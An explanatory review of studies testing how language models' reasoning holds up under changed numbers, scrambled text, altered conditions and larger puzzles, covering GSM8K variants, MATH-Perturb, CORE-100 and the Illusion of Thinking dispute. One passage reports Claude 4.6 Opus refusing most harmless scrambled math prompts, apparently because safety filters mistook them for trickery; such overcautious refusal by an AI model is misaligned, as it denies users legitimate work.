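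Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, kept the new numbers small to avoid the problem of large numbers. A program worked out the calculation behind each problem, chose new numbers that fit it, and computed the new answer. They tested three open-weight models with 31 to 120 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on variants of GSM8K problems, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two collections of shorter, more regular problems.

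These drops overstate the effect of changing the numbers. Barker and colleagues made variants only of problems that a model had already answered correctly, so each model started from 100%. A model that solves each problem nine times in ten would lose 10 points on this test even if the numbers stayed the same. Asking the original questions a second time would show how much of the drop comes from this inconsistency. Some variants may also have wrong answer keys, because a language model helped write them, although the researchers filtered them in several stages. The high scores on the simpler collections suggest that the procedure works, but GSM8K problems are longer and easier to garble.

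Surface changes also affect scores outside mathematics. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 points. The largest drops, nearly 20 points, were in law and ethics. The paper interprets the drops as a sign of contamination, meaning that the models had seen the questions in training. But its search for contaminated questions found the most in science and technology subjects, so contamination may not be the whole explanation. Rewording a legal question without changing its meaning is also harder than replacing the numbers in a sum, so changes in meaning may account for some of the drop.

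### Competition problems in scrambled text

Changing numbers always leaves some doubt about whether the arithmetic became harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided this by leaving the mathematics untouched and altering only how the text appears. They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and made 13 kinds of change:

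| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Altered words (3) | Adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replacing words with their opposites; putting words in wrappers, such as "3(morning)" for "morning" |
| Two problems mixed together (3) | Alternating their lines, their words or their individual characters |
| Reversed order (3) | Reversing the sentences, the words, or the characters within each word |
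| Text on a grid (4) | Writing the text in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or along rows or columns that alternate in direction |

For example, if the text runs along rows in alternating directions, "prime number" in the second row appears as "rebmun emirp". In the prompt, the researchers explained the rule for every change except "not not". A person with pen and paper could recover the original text exactly, and the researchers wrote programs to confirm that this was possible.

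OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Most models did well with altered words, but the open-weight models did poorly with text in reversed order or on a grid. Two of them solved no problems under some of the changes that break words into single characters. Language models read text in chunks that often contain several characters, so these changes replace familiar chunks with unfamiliar ones.

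Even a strong model's score could depend on how the text was laid out. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran along rows and 65% when the same text ran down columns. A person would read the columns more slowly, but would hardly expect about a third of the problems to become unsolvable.

The scrambled problems are surface variants in that the mathematics stays the same, but they also add a second task, decoding the text. A model that fails may have been unable to decode the problem, or may have decoded it and then had too little room left to solve it, because Golikov and colleagues capped each reply at about 32,000 chunks of text and counted any reply that reached the cap as wrong. The results are therefore better evidence about decoding and solving together than about mathematical reasoning alone. Someone who had scrambled text could also unscramble it with a short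 program before giving it to the model.

Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model. A refusal and a wrong answer both count as zero in the average, but a user can see a refusal and take the problem elsewhere.

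In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding step. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt, in their ordinary wording, and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models became less accurate on it as the number of earlier problems grew. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost less accuracy, although the researchers tested them only with four problems. Whether the open-weight models solved a problem depended on what came before it, as with Bhatia's puzzle solver, which failed on boards that it could handle late in a game.

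The researchers also measured how much weight some of these models gave to different parts of the preceding text while solving the last problem. In the middle and later stages of processing, 10% to 16.5% of the weight went to the earlier, irrelevant problems. This fits their view that the working from earlier problems distracts the models, but doesn't prove it, because they did not check whether removing that weight restores accuracy.

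### Measuring success over repeated attempts

All of these studies compare averages. When a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a tester can also ask how often it succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at an item independently succeeds with probability p, then

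pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.97, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is over 99.999%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest. Researchers who test agents on long tasks use pass^k because it suits users who have to rely on every answer.

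Testers often run more than k attempts and average over all the ways of choosing k of them. Suppose a model makes six attempts at an item and gets five right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and 5 of them contain only correct attempts, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/3. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because any four attempts include a correct one.

These formulas apply to one item at a time. Over a whole benchmark, the average pass^4 also depends on how the errors are spread across items. For example, two models could both be right on 97% of single attempts. If one has a 97% chance on every item, its average pass^4 is 88.5%. If the other always solves 97% of the items and never solves the rest, its average is 97%.

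### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* around this difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. They started from silly mistakes that had been widely shared on social media, identified the elementary abilities involved, and wrote new questions for each ability. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign. Reviewers had to agree that a question was simple, that people could answer it without expert knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd.

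The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one starting question, or *seed*, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout and keep the logic. The 18 models made six attempts at each prompt, without web search or the ability to run code. The main results use three measures:

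| Measure | What counts as success | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt at a prompt is correct | 96% to 98% |
| family pass@4 | The model can solve the family at least once within four attempts | 100% |
| family pass^4 | All four attempts at all four prompts in the family are correct, 16 answers in total | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the last two the *Family Reliability Gap*. It was smallest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 7.6 points, and largest for the weakest model, at 80.1 points. The weakest model solved nearly every family at least once, but got all 16 answers right on only 18.6% of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, reached 73.7% on family pass^4.

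The average of 85.8% is not comparable to the 88.5% in the example above, because a family needs 16 correct answers instead of four. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get a whole family right only 61% of the time. The best models did far better than that, so their errors cluster.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors clustered strongly by family. It was right on 97.8% of single attempts. Its family pass^4 would be about 70% if its errors fell independently, and 97.8% if they all fell in families that it always got wrong. The actual figure, 92.4%, is much nearer the second case. All of Astra's errors came from roughly ten families, where it got about 29% of answers wrong, and it made no errors in the other 126 or so.

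This clustering matters for tasks with many steps. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a success rate of 96% to 98% could fail most multi-step tasks as errors add up. If errors were independent, a model with 97% success per step would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. If errors cluster, the failure rate also depends on which families the steps resemble.

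The errors also cluster by type. Of all wrong answers, 73% concern visual perception, including 31% that are mistakes about positions, directions or paths in a picture and 23% that are miscounted objects. However, 58% of the prompts include pictures, so more than half of the errors would involve pictures even if errors were spread evenly. The figures imply that prompts with pictures produce errors at about twice the rate of prompts without them. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text, which would be expected if models misread the picture before they start to reason.

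As with GSM-Symbolic, the prompts in a family are related, so the 544 prompts are not 544 independent tests. Rojas reports that Kelly and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families 10,000 times to calculate the uncertainty in each score. They also kept 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for companies to train on the answers.

### Why the exam does not give an everyday error rate

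Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate seed four times on each of the five models and kept only those with at least one failure in the 20 attempts. A pass@1 of 97% therefore does not mean that a model gets 3% of simple questions wrong.

As an invented example, suppose that 95% of everyday questions are easy, and models get them wrong once in a thousand attempts. The other 5% are hard, and models get them wrong once in five attempts. The overall error rate is then about 1.1%. In 20 attempts, an easy question has a 2% chance of producing at least one failure, and a hard question has a 99% chance. Selecting the questions that produced a failure raises the share of hard questions from 5% to 72%, and the error rate to about 14.5%, thirteen times the everyday rate.

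The true ratio depends on how difficulty varies among everyday questions, which nobody has measured for this purpose. It also depends on the model being tested. Most of the leading models in the results are newer than the five used to choose the seeds, and the exam will be easier for a model that shares fewer weaknesses with those five.

People also made mistakes on the seeds. Faisal reports that four raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least three of the four got right. The top models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, although their figure covers the variations as well as the seeds. The exam therefore does not show that the best models are worse than people at elementary questions.

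The selection distorts comparisons within the exam less. Pass@1 and family pass^4 come from the same prompts, so the difference between them still shows how a model's errors cluster on questions of this kind.

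## Experiments that make a small change to what the answer requires

Suppose a system has learned that adding up prices gives the amount a shopper pays. It will be right for any names and prices, so surface variants will never expose a problem. If the shop starts giving away the cheapest item, the old sum is wrong, and only a system that takes the offer into account will get the new answer. Substantive variants like this can separate systems that look identical on surface variants. Their weakness is that the offer also adds a step, so a system could understand the offer and still make a mistake.

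### Competition problems with a changed condition

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, one simple and one hard. The original method still solves the simple version but fails on the hard one, which needs deeper mathematics. Both stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a different answer, so repeating a memorised answer never works. An independent annotator checked every answer.

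In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people. In ten of these, the seats are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but with the second presenter in the middle. Each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle seat, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

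Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that the three people had to sit together, but then gave the answer to the original problem, 1/12. It solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models and did not let them run code, because a program that tries every case can solve many of the problems. These are the results for six of the models:

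| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. The top three in the table are early reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their scores hardly changed on the simple versions and fell 14 to 16 points on the hard ones, compared with 28 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B lost 27 points, nearly three-quarters of its correct answers, while o1-mini lost only a sixth.

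If these drops came from memorising particular problems, they should be larger for problems that developers were free to train on. Huang and colleagues used problems from both the training part and the test part of MATH. o1-mini scored lower on the hard versions than on the originals, by 14.6 points for problems from the training part and 17.4 points for problems from the test part. This is only weak evidence against memorisation of individual problems, because the test part is also public and may have been in the training data.

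### What the wrong solutions looked like

Huang and colleagues also read some of the wrong solutions, concentrating on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They looked for assumptions or techniques that the model had carried over from the original and that no longer applied. They estimated that these caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Each estimate is based on only 20 errors, so the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly two-thirds.

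Some of these judgements are also debatable. One original problem asks for all integers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard version asks for the smallest n for which ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the equation correctly but listed both solutions, 10 and 13. Huang and colleagues think the model was remembering that the original problem asked for all solutions. It could also be ordinary carelessness, which a tester could check by counting how often the model overlooks the word "smallest" in problems that don't resemble well-known ones.

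If models misapply solutions they have learned, showing them the original solution might make things worse. Huang and colleagues tested this by putting the original problem and its solution before each new version in the prompt. Nearly all models improved on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors but also made new errors equal to 18% to 40% of the earlier total. A model that began with 100 errors might correct 30 and add 25, leaving 95. Any change to a prompt makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so these figures probably overstate both the help and the harm. Still, a user who pastes in a worked example should check that its method fits the new task.

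### The pull of distance against the goal

The car-wash question needs no mathematics, so it is harder to blame a failure on difficulty. *The Model Says Walk* measured what drives the answer in seven open-weight models. For each wording of the question, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to "walk" and "drive" as its immediate answer:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means that the model gives walking the higher probability. A score of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1, and a score of 13.8 to odds of about a million to one.

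The researchers then replaced either the goal ("get my car washed") or the distance ("just 100m away from my home") with a blank, a vaguer phrase, or a phrase with the opposite implication, such as "buy a coffee" for the goal or "100km away" for the distance. They measured how much each replacement changed the score, then divided the effect of changing the distance by the effect of changing the goal. This ratio would be close to zero for a model that understood the errand, because the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance.

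| Model | Wordings answered correctly, of 6 | Average score | Ratio with a blank | Ratio with a vaguer phrase | Ratio with an opposite phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | +13.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | +4.7 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | +12.0 | 37.1 | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | +5.9 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | +2.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | +2.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
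| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | −2.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

An early version of the paper covered only the first six models and reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. Those figures match the last column, where the distance changes by a factor of a thousand. The range for the same six models is 1.2 to 18.7 with a vaguer phrase. The revised paper therefore uses the ratio only to rank the two influences. Distance mattered more than the goal for all six models under every kind of change, but the data do not support a single figure for how much more.

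The researchers also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both a car wash and a coffee shop. Driving is the right answer for the car wash at every distance, because the car has to be there. But each model's preference for walking weakened with distance on both errands, and the two curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The goal only shifted the distance at which a model switched to driving, when it should have decided the answer for the car wash. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

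GPT-OSS-120B chose driving for all six wordings, but its curves also had similar shapes. It leaned towards driving overall, which was enough to give the right answer at short distances. But when Wunderlich asked it to give its reasoning along with its choice, it answered correctly in only one of ten runs. *The Model Says Walk* did not let the models write anything before answering, so its scores describe a model's first inclination. A user who lets a model reason first may get a different answer.

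### Pairs in which the right choice flips

A test made up only of car-wash questions rewards a model that always recommends driving. To prevent this, *The Model Says Walk* introduces CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each question, a hidden requirement rules out the tempting choice. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, so the tempting choice becomes right. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the raters clearly preferred opposite choices for the two versions. Two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed.

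Let p_A be how often a model makes the more demanding choice, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it makes that choice when the requirement is absent. The paper's measure of *selectivity* is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model scores 0 if it always answers "drive" (1 − 1) or always answers "walk" (0 − 0), and 1 if it answers "drive" exactly when it should. The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times. The last column of this table covers only questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination.

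| Model | Demanding choice when needed (p_A) | Demanding choice when not needed (p_R) | Selectivity | Correct when an object must come along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 | 28% |

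The human raters' selectivity was 0.87, so the best model did about as well as people. The human figure may be a little high, since the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often acted on one that wasn't there. A test without the second version of each question would have given it a perfect score. GPT-5.4's weakness was much narrower. It was right less than half the time when the task required bringing an object along, but every time on the other four kinds of requirement, such as an object too heavy to carry or a service that a shop doesn't offer. Its overall score of 91.6% doesn't show this boundary, but a failure map would. The weakness also extended beyond car washes. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

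Testing both versions also changes which remedies seem to work. On an earlier set of 500 questions, the researchers told Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering. The share of questions it got right in all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions with a hidden requirement, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, and the overall gain came from questions where the requirement was absent. On CORE-100, the researchers compared three such prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement of about 4 points.

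Automatic grading can go wrong in the same way. The researchers had a language model mark answers and told it about each pair's hidden requirement. When the requirement was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. A grader that saw only the question, the correct answer and the reply made no such mistakes.

### Newer models and the charge of ambiguity

Whether a recent model passes the car-wash test can depend on its settings. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks scored 51 new runs from May 2026, mostly in consumer apps, and counted 21 failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly recommended walking with its reasoning mode off, but correctly recommended driving with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 answered correctly. The GPT-5.5 result fits Chris Hay's argument, in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, that failures typically come from smaller models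 or from models with reasoning switched off, but GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed even with reasoning on. Horrocks generally ran each setting once, so individual results could change on a second try.

Models may also have learned the answer to this particular question. In the IBM article, Marina Danilevsky, another of the company's researchers, says they have, because the example was on Reddit. Related questions are therefore more informative. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater, and added numbers that make a calculation seem necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models did so in less than 30% of cases.

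These scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed. Their benchmark also lacks matching requests that can be fulfilled, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The models clearly made the opposite error and objected too rarely. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which did well on the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and so probably do better on errands too.

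*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested the common objection that the car-wash question leaves out too much, since the car could already be at the car wash. The paper gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 details that included the car's location and whether it was parked, and accuracy over 20 runs rose from 0% to 30%. Without those details, accuracy was 85% when the model had to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. The missing information was therefore a smaller problem for this model than the order in which it worked.

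However, the user's meaning can still be unclear even when we know where the car is. Someone might ask about walking because they want to check the prices before bringing the car. More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's poll also chose walking, so the original question is a poor basis for strong conclusions. CORE-100 is less open to this objection, because a pair counted only if people agreed on the right choice.

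### Familiar skills under unfamiliar rules

Before the car wash, researchers studied the same kind of failure with *counterfactual tasks*, which apply a familiar skill under changed rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) is the best-known study, and one of its tasks was addition in base 9. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. To add 47 and 38:

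- In the right-hand column, 7 + 8 is fifteen, which is one nine and six left over. Write 6 and carry 1.
- In the left-hand column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

The answer is 86. To check it in ordinary numbers, 47 in base 9 is 4 × 9 + 7 = 43, and 38 is 3 × 9 + 8 = 35. Their total is 78, which is 8 × 9 + 6.

A system that falls back on ordinary addition will answer 85. But both methods give 73 for 41 + 32, so a tester has to choose sums in which at least one column reaches nine. Otherwise, the test cannot detect a system that ignores the new rule.

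*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes a study that tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of the time, on 11 counterfactual tasks. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones, though mostly better than chance. The survey concludes that they had some general ability to solve the tasks but often relied on narrow procedures that did not carry over. Scores from 2023 models are weak evidence about systems at the end of 2026, but later researchers still face the problem of how to interpret such results.

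### When the changed task is also harder

A drop in performance on a changed task may only mean that the task is harder. Most people would make more mistakes in base 9 too, and nobody would conclude that they had only memorised ordinary addition. The cause of the drop matters because it affects where else to expect failures. If the cause is memorised solutions, the system should fail on tasks that resemble well-known ones, even easy tasks, whereas if the cause is difficulty, it should fail on hard tasks, whatever they resemble.

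Models' failures partly match what people find hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that involve inferring an explanation. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right. The paper treats this as evidence against simple memorisation, since models that had seen the problems in training should have solved nearly all of them. A tester therefore cannot assume that a drop in a model's score comes from memorisation without checking how people do. The study covers only one kind of reasoning, and the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

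The objection applies strongly to MATH-Perturb, because its hard versions were designed to be harder. For example, the students raised the degrees of polynomials or made numbers so large that trying every case was no longer practical. The simple versions show how models cope with a new problem of the same kind, but not how much of the remaining drop on the hard versions comes from difficulty. The checks confirmed that the answers were right but did not measure how much harder the problems had become for people.

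The most direct control is to test people on both versions and subtract their drop from the model's. If a model falls from M₀ to M₁ and people fall from P₀ to P₁, the excess drop is

(M₀ − M₁) − (P₀ − P₁).

On the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, the model's loss exceeded people's by 9.6 − 0.4 = 9.2 points on film reviews and by 15.1 − 6.8 = 8.3 points on the dataset about what a phrase refers to. People lost far more on the second dataset, but the part of the model's loss that human difficulty does not explain was almost the same on both. This subtraction is most reliable when people and the model start from similar scores, because a point lost near 100% does not mean the same as a point lost near 50%.

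Another control is to check that the model understands the new rule. For base 9, a tester could ask which number comes after 8 (the answer is 10). *Reasoning or Reciting?* included comprehension checks, and GPT-4 usually passed them but still did worse on the tasks under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had misunderstood the instructions, but the new tasks may still be harder, because a person can know that 10 follows 8 and still forget to carry.

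Testers can also make a task less familiar without making it harder. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". People on the internet often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers but seldom use a shift of 12. The steps for decoding are the same, and a person with pen and paper would find the two about equally hard. If a model decodes one much better than the other, familiarity is a more likely reason than difficulty. CORE-100 comes close to keeping difficulty equal with everyday questions, since its raters gave clear answers to both versions of every pair.

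When no human data exist, the wrong answers can help show whether a system is repeating an old solution or just finding the new problem harder. A system that repeats an old solution should make a particular mistake, such as 85 for the base-9 sum or 1/12 for the round table, while difficulty alone should produce more varied errors. Huang and colleagues counted how often a model's wrong answer to a hard version was the correct answer to the original. Such answers made up less than 10% of errors for 15 of the 18 models. The three exceptions, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, were among the strongest models in the test. Stronger models make fewer calculation errors, so carried-over answers make up a larger share of their mistakes. This count misses cases where a model applies the old method to new numbers and gets a new wrong answer. A tester can catch those by working out beforehand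 what the old method would give on each changed problem.

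## Experiments that make a puzzle larger until the system fails

Testers who change a task's rules often make it harder unintentionally. Other researchers keep the rules fixed and increase the puzzle's size to make it harder. The neighbouring task is then the same puzzle with one more piece, so the boundary of the system's competence can be given as a number of pieces.

The Tower of Hanoi is the standard example. N disks of different sizes lie on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver first has to move the N − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The solver then moves the largest disk and puts the other N − 1 back on top. If M(N) is the fewest moves for N disks, then

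M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(N) = 2^N − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. A short program can carry out the system's moves one by one, reject illegal ones and check where the stack ends up, so the tester needs no answer key and learns which move went wrong first. The tester can run several attempts at each size and plot the success rate against the number of disks.

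### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Apple that shares members with the GSM-Symbolic team. The team used four puzzles to find the size at which success fell to nearly zero, which they call collapse.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where the reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
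| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, with no actor near another agent unless their own agent is present | 11 for three pairs in a two-seat boat | 3 pairs |
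| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one, moving only the top blocks | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

The researchers compared reasoning models with versions that answer without long reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, both kinds failed almost every time.

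The reasoning models also began to write less reasoning as they neared the collapse, although most were far below the token limit. When the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble both finding a procedure and carrying one out.

Most of the support for this conclusion comes from the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm in the prompt determines every move. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was to try each legal move and back out of dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

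### The dispute over what the puzzles measured

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment, partly because the longest answers exceeded the output limit. At about 10 tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. The moves for 12 disks fit, at about 41,000 tokens, but those for 13 disks take about 82,000. Failures on towers of more than 12 disks are therefore no evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those towers.

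The limit does not explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. It seemed to in an earlier version of the comment, which assumed that models write out the whole list again after every step. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens are enough for six disks but not for seven, which is almost exactly where the models began to fail. Commenters pointed out that models do not work this way, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. The comment had also stated 5 tokens a move while its formulas used 10. In the corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

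Lawsen still argues that models cut long answers short, and cites one that wrote it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues note that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The researchers had used a three-seat boat for the larger groups, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, and had counted the models' failures on those cases as errors. They removed the cases, but replied that the models had mostly collapsed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. The correction therefore doesn't change the point at which they found the collapse.

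In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model had little trouble with a two-seat boat, and with a four-seat boat it reliably took 100 pairs across. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is separated from their agent. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but all of them follow the same pattern. With three seats, there is no room for a second pair, so the solver has to split pairs up without breaking the rule.

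The same researchers also tested whether long answers cause the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer cannot fully explain the failures.

Lawsen's last experiment asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the test to letting a student use software in an integration exam. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself, but someone who only wants the list of moves is better off asking for the program.

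### How small errors produce a sudden drop

If errors are independent, a model that makes each move correctly with probability p gets all M moves right with probability p^M, just as with pass^k. With an error rate of 0.1% per move, the chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle is 0.999^1023, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | Success with 0.1% errors per move | Success with 1% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
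| 6 | 63 | 94% | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Almost 0 |

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, so the drop looks sudden. A model that gets 99 moves in 100 right at every size would still collapse at about the sizes that Shojaee and colleagues observed. A sharp drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model stops reasoning at that point.

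Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable one. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random choices don't explain the collapse, but errors can still accumulate because the most probable token is sometimes wrong.

A constant error rate does not fully explain these failures, however, because it implies that the first mistake comes after the same average number of moves in any long puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

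Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors build up in a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token gets, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. For q = 2 it becomes

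accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If accuracy is 63% at some length, this formula gives 98% at half that length and 22% at twice the length. A constant error rate would give 80% and 40%. Accuracy thus stays high for longer and then falls faster.

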